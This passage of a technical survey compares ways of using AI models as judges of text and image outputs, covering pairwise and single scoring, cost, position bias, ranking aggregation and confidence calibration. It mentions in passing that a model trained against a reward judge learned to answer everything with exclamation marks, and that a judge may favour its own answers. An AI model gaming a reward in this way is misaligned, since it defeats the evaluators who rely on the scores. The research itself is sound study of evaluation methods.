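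The two tables together cast doubt on how well judges find errors when comparing answers in pairs. If "no effect" means the same for harmless edits as for real errors, Gemini picked the original answer in 86.9% of pairs with a real error and 85.4% of pairs with a harmless edit. For images, it picked the original slightly more often when the edit was harmless. On this reading, the judges detected that the versions differed and favoured the original, but their choices showed almost nothing about whether the difference mattered. Single scores distinguished real errors from harmless edits a little better. Gemini's score for text changed after 67.7% of real errors and 56.6% of harmless edits.

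Some of these preferences for the original may be reasonable. The harmless edits began as attempts to plant an error, but annotators decided that they did not deserve a lower score. An edited answer can deserve the same score as the original and still be slightly less precise.

A judge may prefer one of two equally good outputs, so a pairwise win does not show that the losing output has a fault. Random preferences average out over many comparisons, but preferences based on length, style or some other irrelevant feature do not. A developer could then conclude that one model is better than another when the two are equally accurate. Including some pairs of known equal quality would show how often this happens.

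Judges vary greatly in how often they call a tie. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4V did so about as often as people, while the early Gemini and LLaVA models nearly always picked a winner. Li, Qu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B called ties too readily. It did so on 65.4% of the pairs that people considered equal, but also on nearly 40% of the pairs in which people had a clear preference.

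Removing the tie option raised the judge's accuracy on pairs with a clear human preference from 54.9% to 83.9%. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it must have been right on about 75% of the pairs it had previously called equal, so the tie option had hidden useful information about them. *GenArena* forces a choice for this reason, and counts a tie only if the verdict changes when the two images are swapped.

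### Criteria, reference answers and reasoning

Khan and colleagues tried several changes to the plain prompt. The most effective was to name criteria, such as trustworthiness, visual grounding and completeness, and ask for a separate score or verdict on each. When the models scored text singly, this lowered Claude's misses from 41.6% to 24.6% and GPT-5.4's from 44.1% to 28.2%. When they compared images in pairs, it lowered Gemini's from 31.5% to 17.7%. Describing what each score from 1 to 5 means, without naming criteria, did not help and raised Claude's misses on text to 47.6%. Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison with named criteria.

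The gain in single scoring may not reflect better judgment. A judge that gives several scores has more chances to change one, and an error counts as missed only if every relevant score stays the same. Harmless edits also changed the scores more often. With named criteria, the share of real errors that changed Claude's scores rose by 17 percentage points, but so did the share of harmless edits that changed them. Claude reacted to more differences but was no better at telling which mattered. Gemini's gain on pairs of images came with a similar rise in how often it preferred one of two equally good options.

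A reference answer makes single scoring more sensitive to errors. With the original output as the reference, Gemini gave a perfect score of 5 to 15.1% of the text answers and 21.7% of the images that contained errors. For images, this is better than comparing pairs with a plain prompt but worse than comparing pairs with named criteria. The comparison is loose, because a judge that rarely gives a 5 will do well by this measure even if it misses the errors.

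The test was also easy because the reference and the candidate differed only in the planted error, so Khan and colleagues repeated it with new references that were correct but worded or drawn differently. Gemini's miss rate rose to 18.8% on text but fell to 16.5% on images, and Qwen3.5 showed the same pattern. Khan and colleagues suggest that judges of text rely partly on how closely the wording matches, while judges of images benefit from seeing a different correct picture. Laskar and colleagues found no significant difference between the small chart judges' performance with and without a reference.

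More reasoning did not reliably help. Khan and colleagues first used the highest reasoning setting throughout, then reran the best prompts at lower settings. For single scores, more reasoning reduced misses on text, but the medium setting was best on images. For pairs, the low and medium settings generally did better than the high one. Khan and colleagues could not see the models' reasoning, so the cause is unknown. Chen and colleagues found something similar in 2024 when they had GPT-4V do three extra steps of analysis before judging. It invented fewer details, but its correlation with human scores fell from 0.557 to 0.299 on ten of the datasets, and its accuracy in pairs without ties fell from 80.6% to 72.8%.

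### How much of the advantage is finer resolution?

A judge may slightly favor the correct version of an answer over one with an error and still score both 4, which FOCUS counts as a miss. In a pairwise comparison, the same slight preference can be enough to produce the right verdict. Part of the advantage of pairs may therefore come from asking the judge for a choice instead of a score, and not from showing it both outputs at once.

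If a coin toss decided every case in which the single score stayed the same, and every changed score went down, Gemini would fail to prefer the original in about 16% of text cases, compared with 13.1% in pairs. For images, it would fail in 23% of cases, compared with 31.5% in pairs, and the other three judges would also do better on images singly than in pairs. The second assumption favors single scoring too much, because FOCUS counts any change in the score as a detection, even if the answer with the error got the higher score. Still, the published miss rates alone cannot show that judges detect more errors in pairs.

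The judges' written explanations suggest that score resolution is only part of the answer. Khan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to search Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations of its verdicts for any mention of an error. In single scoring, the judge sometimes described an error without lowering the score, but counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly. If coarse scores were hiding most of the errors the judge detected, more of them should have appeared in the explanations, unless the judge left out errors it judged minor.

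*GenArena* gives more direct evidence, from pairs of edited images that Qwen3-VL-8B scored singly from 0 to 10. The image that people preferred got the higher score in 58.3% of the pairs, the same score in 23.5% and the lower score in 18.2%. When the judge compared the two images directly, it chose the preferred one 83.7% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would raise the accuracy of single scoring to about 70%, which closes nearly half of the gap. Breaking every tie correctly would raise it to only 81.8%. On these images, coarse scores can therefore explain much of the advantage of comparing in pairs, but not all of it, unless finer scores would also correct some of the pairs that the judge put in the wrong order.

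### Averaging over score-token probabilities

Finer scores are available without changing the scale. A developer can average the judge's score-token probabilities, where p(s) is the probability of the score s:

average score = Σ s × p(s)

Suppose that a judge gives two answers a 4, with these probabilities:

| Answer | "3" | "4" | "5" | Score given | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
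| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

The printed scores are tied, but the averages show that the judge leaned towards answer A.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this method on judges of text, using a scale of 1 to 9. On RewardBench, a set of pairs with known preferences, GPT-4o's most likely scores put 84.0% of pairs in the right order, with each tie counting as half right. Averaging raised this to 88.0%, about 60% of the way to the 90.5% that GPT-4o reached when it compared the answers in pairs.

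Nearly all of this gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal in 17% of the pairs, and the averages were right in 72% of those. A longer scale did not have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-4o score from 1 to 99, its most likely scores were still equal in 20% of the pairs.

Averaging made single scoring the better format for a smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B. It reached 79.3% with averaged single scores and at most 74.2% when it picked the better answer of a pair. *GenArena* found otherwise for multimodal models of similar size, but it compared pairwise judging only with printed single scores, not averaged ones.

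The same method could test the explanation on FOCUS, in three steps:

1. The judge scores the original and the edited version separately, and the tester records how often the version with a real error has the lower average.
2. The judge compares the same versions in pairs without a tie option, so that guessing gives 50% in both formats.
3. The tester repeats both steps on the harmless edits, to see whether real errors lower the average more than harmless changes do.

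If averaged single scores did as well as pairs, the advantage of pairs in FOCUS would come mostly from finer resolution. A clear remaining advantage for pairs would mean that seeing both outputs together helps the judge find errors.

Averaging over a judge's score probabilities has two practical problems. The first is that some providers do not disclose the probabilities, although averaging the scores from repeated runs is a rough substitute. The second is that reasoning before scoring can concentrate the probability on one score, which reduces the benefit of averaging, and all four judges in FOCUS used reasoning at the highest setting. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, it put more of its probability on a single score, and the gain from averaging on RewardBench fell from 4.0 points to 2.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash already put more than 99% of its probability on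 one score in most of the cases that Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues studied, so averaging would change few of its scores. A fair test would therefore need to include judges that score without writing out their reasoning first.

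## What does each format cost, and when is it worth ranking a whole list?

Listwise judging puts every candidate into one call, which makes it the cheapest way to rank several text answers about the same image. It saves much less when the candidates are generated images, because the judge has to process every image whichever judging format is used. In one test of 13 judges, some strong models picked the best of four answers as accurately from a list as from pairs, but two of the 13 did much worse with a list.

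### Calls and input tokens

The number of calls depends on the number of candidates, N:

| Format | Calls | Calls for N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | N | 8 |
| All pairs, one order | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 |
| All pairs, both orders | N(N − 1) | 56 |
| Listwise | 1 for each ordering tried | 1 |

Comparing every pair of N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, because each candidate is compared with N − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Running each pair in both orders doubles that number.

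Calls differ in length, so input tokens are a better guide to cost. Suppose that an image takes 1,000 tokens, a question or prompt 100, and a text answer 300. Eight candidates then require these totals:

| Format | Eight answers about one image | Eight generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 × 1,400 = 11,200 | 8 × 1,100 = 8,800 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 × 1,700 = 95,200 | 56 × 2,100 = 117,600 |
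| Listwise, one ordering | 1,100 + 8 × 300 = 3,500 | 100 + 8 × 1,000 = 8,100 |

Pairs are expensive because each candidate appears in 14 calls. The difference between pointwise and listwise judging comes from the material that all candidates share. If the shared part has S tokens and each candidate has C, the totals are:

pointwise = N × (S + C)

listwise = S + N × C

Listwise judging therefore saves (N − 1) × S tokens. With text answers, the candidates share the image and the question, so listwise judging saves 7 × 1,100 = 7,700 tokens, or 69%. With generated images, they share only the 100-token prompt, so it saves 700 tokens, or 8%.

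Trying three orderings of the list raises the total to 10,500 for the text answers, still slightly less than pointwise judging, and to 24,300 for the images, nearly three times as much as pointwise judging. Long grading instructions favour lists because they add to the shared part. The number of tokens per image also varies between models. *You Only Judge Once* reports that Qwen3-VL can use up to 16,384 tokens for one image.

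### Output tokens and caching

Providers usually charge more for the tokens a judge writes than for those it reads. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token and the judge writes 300 tokens about each answer in either format, the 2,400 output tokens for eight answers cost as much as 12,000 input tokens. For the text answers, this brings the total to the equivalent of 23,200 input tokens for pointwise judging and 15,500 for a list, so the list's saving falls from 69% to 33%. A list saves more if the judge writes only the final order.

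Caching also narrows the gap. Many providers charge less when successive prompts start with the same content, because they can reuse the earlier computation. If the image and question come first and repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input for eight pointwise calls costs as much as 4,270 ordinary tokens, close to the 3,500 for a list. The input cost of comparing every pair in both orders falls from 95,200 tokens to the equivalent of about 40,750. Caching saves little when generated images are judged pointwise, because only the text prompt repeats.

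Cost also differs from waiting time. A developer can run 56 short calls at once, but a judge that discusses eight candidates in one call has to write about them one after another.

### Position bias

Pairs need both orders because many judges favour a candidate for its place in the prompt. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* measured this position bias on HPDv3, a set of paired images with known human preferences. Each judge compared the pairs in their original order and then with the images swapped. Agreement with people, in percent:

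| Judge | Original order | Swapped | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5 | 49.9 | 67.2 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.7 | 56.1 | 72.4 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 61.5 | 76.6 | 30.2 |

Gaps this large suggest that the original order usually put the preferred image in the position the judges favoured. Testing only that order would have overstated Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by 15 points. If the model always picked a winner, the two figures imply that swapping the images changed its choice on between 30% and 47% of pairs.

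Written criteria reduced Gemini's gap only to 27.8 points. Adding examples of human preferences reduced it to 8.9 points and raised average accuracy to 90.8%. The examples came from the same benchmark's training data, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of images.

Another measure is how often the judge changes its preferred candidate because it picks the same position again when the two candidates swap places. *AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to judges of video. One judge's rate can vary widely with the material. UniRM, a general reward model, changed its preference on 29.9% of pairs in a benchmark of video aesthetics but on only 10.4% in GenAI-Bench, a benchmark of general preferences. Han and colleagues also trained two judges, and on the aesthetics benchmark the one that wrote out its reasoning changed its preference more often than the one that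 did not, 21.1% against 16.4%.

A judge may change its choice when the candidates are swapped because it prefers one position or because it is guessing on a close pair, in which case it will contradict itself half the time. Suppose swapping changes a judge's choice on 20 of 100 pairs. If it picked whichever candidate came first in 18 of them and whichever came second in 2, it favours the first position. If the split is 10 and 10, it is inconsistent but has no overall preference for either position.

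*Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) uses a stricter measure of accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. A judge that always picks the first candidate scores 0% on this measure, compared with 50% on ordinary accuracy when the order is random. Random guessing scores 25% on the stricter measure.

Judging each pair in both orders cancels out a constant preference for one position on average, but the developer still has to decide what to do when the two verdicts conflict. They can record a tie or average the judge's probabilities before choosing a winner. For example, if a judge gives candidate A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the verdicts conflict, but the average is 65% in favour of A.

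Wang and colleagues found that averaging first recovered much of the information in conflicting verdicts on text. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 56.7% to 73.1% with the same number of calls. In both cases, the judge wrote an explanation and could declare a tie.

Lists are harder to correct, because eight candidates have 40,320 possible orders. Eight orderings are enough to put each candidate in each position once if the first candidate moves to the end after every call. That would take 28,000 tokens for the text answers. A few random orderings use fewer tokens but balance the positions only approximately.

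Pointwise judging also has a position bias if the prompt lists a description for each possible score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rearranging the descriptions for six open models that judged text. If there are five options and each score appears equally often in every position, an unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias.

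For the judges that benefited from averaging over ten orderings of the descriptions, three orderings gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave 85%. Reordering the descriptions also changed which candidate came first on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. But using three orderings would raise the pointwise total from 11,200 tokens to 33,600, and averaging over several wordings of the instructions multiplies the number of tokens in the same way.

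### Preference cycles

Pairwise verdicts can contradict each other even without position bias. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which leaves no consistent order. Such a cycle can arise from random errors between close candidates, or because the judge weighs different features in different pairs, such as colour in one and legible text in another. If a judge decided every pair by a coin toss, a quarter of all groups of three would form a cycle on average, or 14 of the 56 groups among eight candidates.

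People's verdicts contain cycles too. For its video benchmark, *You Only Judge Once* collected about 94,000 pairwise judgments from 1,116 crowdworkers and combined them into 57,998 links, each pointing from one answer to another. An algorithm removed 22% of the links to eliminate the cycles, leaving 45,036. Each pair of answers to a question had only about one judgment on average, so many of the cycles may reflect careless or arbitrary choices.

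Single scores and rankings can't form cycles, because each puts the candidates in one order. The judge is no more consistent in these formats, and its uncertainty shows up as ties or as rankings that change when the developer shuffles the list.

### Turning verdicts into one scale

The usual way to turn pairwise verdicts into one scale is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each candidate i a strength sᵢ. The probability that i beats j is:

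P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

A program finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C in 75%, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, or a 90% chance, even if nobody has compared them directly. A developer can therefore compare only a sample of the pairs, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the candidates. The model also turns cycles into a single order by fitting the strengths to all the comparisons at once.

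The strengths are relative, because adding the same amount to each one changes no prediction. The model also assumes that a single scale explains all the verdicts. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that standard versions treat all comparisons as equally reliable, which is a poor assumption when the judges differ in quality.

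For full rankings, the Borda count is simpler. With N candidates, first place earns N − 1 points, second place earns N − 2, and last place earns 0. Dividing by N − 1 puts the result between 0 and 1, and averaging over many rankings gives each candidate's score. In a ranking without ties, the score is the share of rivals that the candidate beat. The score therefore depends on which rivals are included, and adding a very weak model raises the scores of all the others.

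Measures of agreement between two rankings can also differ. Park and colleagues use the same measure as the 2024 benchmark, the Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. Kendall's τ (tau) counts pairs instead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If the correct order is ABCD, both BACD and BCDA are two edits away. But BACD has one of the six pairs in the wrong order, for a τ of 0.67, while BCDA puts the best candidate last and has a τ of 0.

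### A hidden reference in the list

A judge can return a ranking without having compared the candidates properly. *Looks Right, Works Right* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks for this in its benchmark, MobileForge, where six models rebuild 29 mobile apps from screenshots and a judge ranks the resulting screens by how closely they match the original design. Wu and colleagues add an unlabelled copy of the original to the list, which a judge that compares the images should rank first. If the judge puts it anywhere else, Wu and colleagues discard the ranking and run the call again.

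The researchers chose whole-list ranking after a small trial with three screens and five models. Comparing all pairs in both orders took 60 calls, and position bias affected 23.3% of the comparisons. Ranking the whole list for each screen in three shuffled orders took 9 calls, and the hidden original came first every time.

The 23.3% figure is very uncertain because it represents only 7 of 30 pairs, ten from each of three screens, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 12% to 41%. The list rankings also changed with the order in which items were presented. Rankings from different shuffles had a τ of 0.82, so about 9% of pairs changed places. Two random shuffles reverse any given pair only half the time, so the rate among reversed pairs may have been about 18%, not far from the rate in pairwise judging. The trial's evidence that lists are less biased is therefore weaker than its evidence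 that they are cheaper.

The full benchmark has 701 test cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked each one in three orders. This took about 2,100 calls before any repeats, while comparing all pairs in both orders would have taken 21,030. On 55 cases that people also ranked, the judge's rankings correlated with theirs at τ = 0.716, which means about 86% of pairs were in the same order. The judge and the people agreed on the best screen in 83.6% of those cases.

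Wu and colleagues also had the judge score the screens from 1 to 5:

| Model | Borda score from lists | Average single score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.906 | 2.99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.542 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.513 | 2.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.339 | 2.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.186 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.130 | 1.60 |

Rankings and single scores put the six models in the same order. Rankings separated the models more clearly, but only the single scores show that even the best model averaged below 3 out of 5. Rankings may still be more useful for comparing individual screens, because single scores produced ties between close candidates in the trial.

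The hidden original can be used to identify a judge that is guessing. With six other candidates, a random ranking would put it first only one time in seven. But recognising an exact copy is much easier than ordering six imperfect ones, so a judge can put the original first and still rank the rest poorly.

A judge can also fail for reasons unrelated to visual perception. In a screening test on 33 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the original first almost every time, but GPT-5.1 did so in only about 35% of calls. In its explanations, GPT-5.1 correctly identified the original but often ranked it last on the grounds that a reference did not belong among the candidates. A clearer instruction might have solved this.

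As a further check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the models on 139 cases. Its overall ranking differed from Gemini's only in the positions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Wu and colleagues found no sign that either judge gave higher scores to models from its own company.

### Scoring every candidate in one pass

*You Only Judge Once* presents a trained reward model that returns a score for each candidate instead of a written ranking. It works in four steps:

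1. The input contains the image or video, the question and all the answers, with a special marker between answers.
2. The model processes this input once, without writing any text.
3. A small added network converts the model's internal state at the end of each answer into a score.
4. In training, the model learns to give the best answer the highest score.

If r is a score, the training minimises this loss:

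loss = −log( exp(r_best) / Σ exp(rᵢ) )

With two answers, this is the same as fitting the Bradley-Terry model. Training on the full order gave slightly lower average accuracy over six benchmarks than training on only the best answer (63.8% against 64.8%).

The model reads from left to right, so an answer's score can reflect the answers before it but not those after it. Shuffling the answers during training discourages a preference for one position, but an answer's score can still depend on which answers come before it.

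The measured speeds are consistent with the token counts. With the example sizes above, scoring four text answers about one image takes 5,600 tokens separately and 2,300 jointly, a ratio of 2.4. On an H100 graphics processor, scoring four answers about images jointly needed about 2.3 times less computation than scoring them separately and took half the time. For video, where the shared input is much longer, joint scoring needed 4.0 times less computation and was up to 3.9 times faster. Its running time stayed almost constant from 2 to 16 answers about a video.

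*You Only Judge Once* uses the two parts of MR²Bench to test accuracy on more than two answers. MR²Bench-Image has 240 questions about user-uploaded images, divided equally between visual questions, reasoning and safety. People ranked answers from eight models. MR²Bench-Video has 495 questions with answers from 19 models. In the main test, the judge picks the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

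The one-pass model, built on the 4-billion-parameter Molmo2-4B, scored 62.5% on images and 50.7% on video. Molmo2-4B without this training, comparing the answers in pairs, scored 61.7% and 43.2%. The training helped on video, but the difference on images was only two questions. GPT-5 scored 87.1% on images, far ahead of every other judge. It had also written some of the answers, so a preference for its own work could have raised its score if people often ranked that work first.

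In a separate test with less training data, joint scoring was more accurate than separate scoring for Molmo2-4B, averaging 64.8% against 54.0% over six benchmarks. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-VL-4B, at 65.1% against 63.0%, and separate scoring was better on three of the four benchmarks that compare two answers. For both models, joint scoring was better at picking the best of four answers. The two methods used different training losses, so the gain may not come entirely from scoring the answers together.

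Joint scoring also worked better as a reward for training another model. It raised Molmo2-4B's win rate on WildVision, a test in which GPT-4 judges open-ended answers, from 54.6% to 60.2%. The best of four attempts with separate scoring reached 55.8%. In one of the others, the model learned to answer everything with exclamation marks. Differences in training settings between the runs may account for some of the gap.

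### One list or many pairs?

*You Only Judge Once* also compares lists and pairs directly for ordinary judges. Each judge either compared all six pairs of four answers, with the most wins deciding, or saw all four at once and chose the best. Some results, in percent:

| Judge | Images, pairs | Images, list | Video, pairs | Video, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9 | 72.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |
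| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1 | 70.0 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8 | 67.5 | 49.9 | 50.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.0 | 52.1 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| R1-Reward | 58.8 | 40.0 | 44.9 | 36.0 |

For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranking a single list was as accurate as making six comparisons. With the example sizes, ranking the list would use 2,300 input tokens instead of 10,200. Other models did worse with lists. InternVL3-78B lost 13 points on images, so a large model is not necessarily good at ranking them. R1-Reward, a small reward model that normally compares two answers, lost 19.

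Wang and colleagues found a similar result for text with GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, a set of answers with human preferences, GPT-4o put 86.8% of pairs in the right order when asked directly for the final ranking, about the same as their best pairwise results. That fell to 83.7% when it first wrote out its verdict on every pair. The direct ranking also had the most position bias, so the list still needs to be shuffled.

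Lists do better in these results than in those of 2024, when batch ranking was GPT-4V's weakest format. The judges are newer, but the task in *You Only Judge Once* is also easier, because the judge only has to find the best of four answers, without ordering the other three.

### Choosing a format

A filter that accepts or rejects each output needs single scores, because all eight answers to a question may be wrong. Single scores also let a developer add a ninth answer later without judging the first eight again.

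If the judge is strong, ranking the whole list is the best starting point for choosing one of several text answers about the same image. Ranking eight answers in three shuffled orders costs less than scoring each answer once, and it shows whether the winner depends on the order. A developer should first test the judge on labelled lists of the intended length, because the comparisons above between lists and pairs used only four to six answers.

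With generated images, ranking a whole list saves little, and a mixed method may be better. The judge can score all eight images one at a time, then compare the best three in pairs, in both orders. This takes 21,400 input tokens, less than a fifth of what comparing all pairs would take. The method fails if the best image doesn't score high enough to reach the pairwise stage, so any images tied at the cut-off should be included in it.

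A knockout tournament uses 29,400 tokens for the same images, judging 7 pairs in both orders. It is riskier because one wrong verdict against the best candidate eliminates it. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the best candidate would survive three rounds only about half the time.

Ranking models over many prompts requires far fewer comparisons per prompt. Suppose eight models each answer 500 questions about images. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 28,000 calls. Comparing only two random pairs per question, also in both orders, takes 2,000 calls and 3.4 million input tokens, less than the 5.6 million needed to score every answer singly. Each model still takes part in about 250 comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry model can combine into one ranking. If the developer also needs to know how good the models are, they can score a sample of the answers singly.

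For reward training, where a judge may have to score hundreds of thousands of answers, a small one-pass model is worth considering if there is enough preference data to train it. It saves the most computation when the answers share a long video or a large image. It gives no written reasons for its scores, so a developer who wants to know why an answer scored well will need another judge.

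## Can a judge's confidence be made to match how often it is right?

On average, a judge's confidence can be made to match how often it is right, for material like the examples used to correct it. With 20 human labels and ten wordings of its instructions, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) on pairs of generated images fell to 0.091, from 0.260 for a single wording picked at random. But the simplest corrections only change what a given confidence means, and do not help a developer find the wrong verdicts. Many newer judges are harder to calibrate because they don't provide probabilities and give nearly the same verdict on every run.

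### Where a confidence comes from

The most direct source of a confidence score is the probability that a judge gives to the token carrying its verdict. This costs nothing extra, but many current models do not return it. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic provided no token probabilities for any Claude model, and OpenAI withheld them from its reasoning models whenever reasoning was on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists no setting that turns reasoning off, so the same limit probably applies to that model. A user reports in the forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not return token probabilities either, although Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

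Even when a provider discloses the probabilities, they may contain no information. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check text claims against source documents and return its analysis and verdict in JSON. At least 99.4% of the verdicts had a probability above 0.999, which leaves almost no variation for calibration to use. As with scores, a likely reason is that the judge writes its analysis before its verdict.

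A developer can instead ask the judge to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for seven models, though the models were answering multiple-choice questions about images, not judging. On MMBench, a general test, GPT-4o's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did (AUC 0.913 against 0.697). Its stated confidence was slightly closer to its accuracy (ECE 0.060 against 0.076).

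The better source of confidence varies with the model and the task. On the expert-level questions of MMMU-Pro, the stated confidence of a small open model, InternVL2.5-4B, had an AUC of 0.777. Its token probabilities had an AUC of 0.316, which means its wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than its right ones. When Dang and colleagues combined both sources in a small regression, GPT-4o's ECE on MMBench fell to 0.019, but its AUC stayed at about 0.91.

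The other option is to run the judge several times and count how often it gives the same verdict. This works with any model, but it multiplies the compute needed and measures only how stable the judge is. If the judge misreads a chart the same way every time, its verdicts will agree perfectly despite the error.

Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026), in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, show that a judge can give the same answer every time whether or not most people agree with it. They asked ten people to choose between two valid charts of the same data, for 24 pairs of charts, and ran each judge ten times on every pair. For a question about stock prices, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the chart that nine of the ten people preferred, in all ten runs. For a question about video game sales, both chose a heatmap in all ten runs, while nine of the ten people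 preferred the other chart.

Those two models, as well as GPT-5 Chat and GPT-4V, each varied less than the human panel on 21 to 24 of the 24 pairs. A predictor that matched the panel's real division of opinion would vary less than the panel on about 11 pairs, and on 15 at most. The fifth judge, Phi-4 Multimodal, varied about as much as people did, but in 57% of its responses it misidentified the chart type or failed to name one. Bakshi and colleagues attribute its apparently good calibration to instability.

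### Correcting confidence with labelled examples

The standard corrections start from a set of verdicts that people have marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling adjusts a confidence s with a single number, T:

corrected confidence = σ( log(s / (1 − s)) / T ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The formula turns the confidence into log odds, divides by T and turns the result back into a probability. If T is 2, this takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, a confidence of 0.75. A confidence of 0.99 becomes about 0.91. A program picks the T that makes the labelled outcomes most likely. An overconfident judge gets a T above 1.

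Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another. It can therefore lower a judge's confidence from 0.9 to 0.4 if the judge is right only 40% of the time when its confidence is 0.9.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises. It works in three steps:

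1. Sort the labelled verdicts by confidence and give each a value of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.
2. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, merge the two and give both their average.
3. Repeat until the values never fall.

Suppose five verdicts have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and their values are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A future verdict at 0.9 would then get a confidence of 100% based on two examples.

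*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes the same problem in real data. On a group of 25 items, isotonic regression returned exactly 0 or 1 for every item, which an automatic filter would treat as certainty. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) also found that isotonic regression overfits when a judge's scores take only a few values, and recommends Platt scaling when there are few labels.

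A few labels can be enough to calibrate a judge if they come from the task where the developer will use it. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested this with text judges on eight tasks. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved the Brier score by 0.171 on average and made it worse in 9% of cases. Platt scaling fitted on a different task made it worse in 34%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the test, Platt scaling worsened the Brier score by 0.052 with labels from another task and improved it by the same amount with labels from the new task.

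Fitting a correction to a small sample can also worsen confidence that was already well calibrated. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), another study of text judging, temperature scaling fitted on 32 to 64 verdicts raised the log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, on two of three tasks. The judge's ECE on those two tasks was only 0.01 and 0.03 before scaling. On the third task, where the ECE was 0.07, the log loss fell from 0.496 to 0.304. A developer should therefore keep some labels out of the fitting to check that the correction helps.

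Isotonic regression can also convert a judge's scores to the human scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert scores to correct three judges that had graded multimodal models' diagnoses more strictly than the experts. After the correction, the average difference from the experts was zero. A zero average difference does not prove that the judges were informative. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of text judges, giving every answer the same score removed the average error almost as well as correcting the judges' scores did. The best corrected scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual human ratings.

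### Combining several wordings of the prompt

A judge's confidence also depends on how the developer words the instructions. A prompt ensemble asks for the same verdict in several wordings and combines the probabilities. The simplest version is a plain average over N prompts, where p(y | x, a) is the probability of verdict y on the candidates x with prompt a:

p(y | x) = (1/N) × Σₐ p(y | x, a)

If the judge gives 0.95 with one wording and 0.45 with another, the average is 0.70. Wherever the wordings disagree, averaging lowers the confidence.

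A plain average gives poor prompts as much influence as good ones. Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, proposed learning a weight for each prompt from a small labelled set. They developed the method for classifying text. The weights wₐ add up to 1 and maximise this objective:

Σₐ wₐ × Lₐ − Σₐ wₐ × log wₐ

Here Lₐ is the sum, over all the labelled examples, of the log of the probability that prompt a gave to the correct verdict. The first term favours prompts that fit the labels. The second is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are equal, so it keeps the method from relying on one prompt without good evidence. The best weights have a simple form:

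wₐ = exp(Lₐ) / Σ exp(L_b), summed over all prompts b

Small differences between prompts quickly add up to large differences in weight. Suppose one prompt gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.75 on each of 20 labelled pairs, and another gives it 0.70. The ratio of their weights is (0.75 / 0.70)²⁰, or about 4, so the first prompt gets a weight of 0.80 and the second 0.20.

Slyman and colleagues extended the method to generated images, on the theory that the best wording depends on the picture. A prompt about lighting and focus may suit photographs better than abstract art. Their version has four steps:

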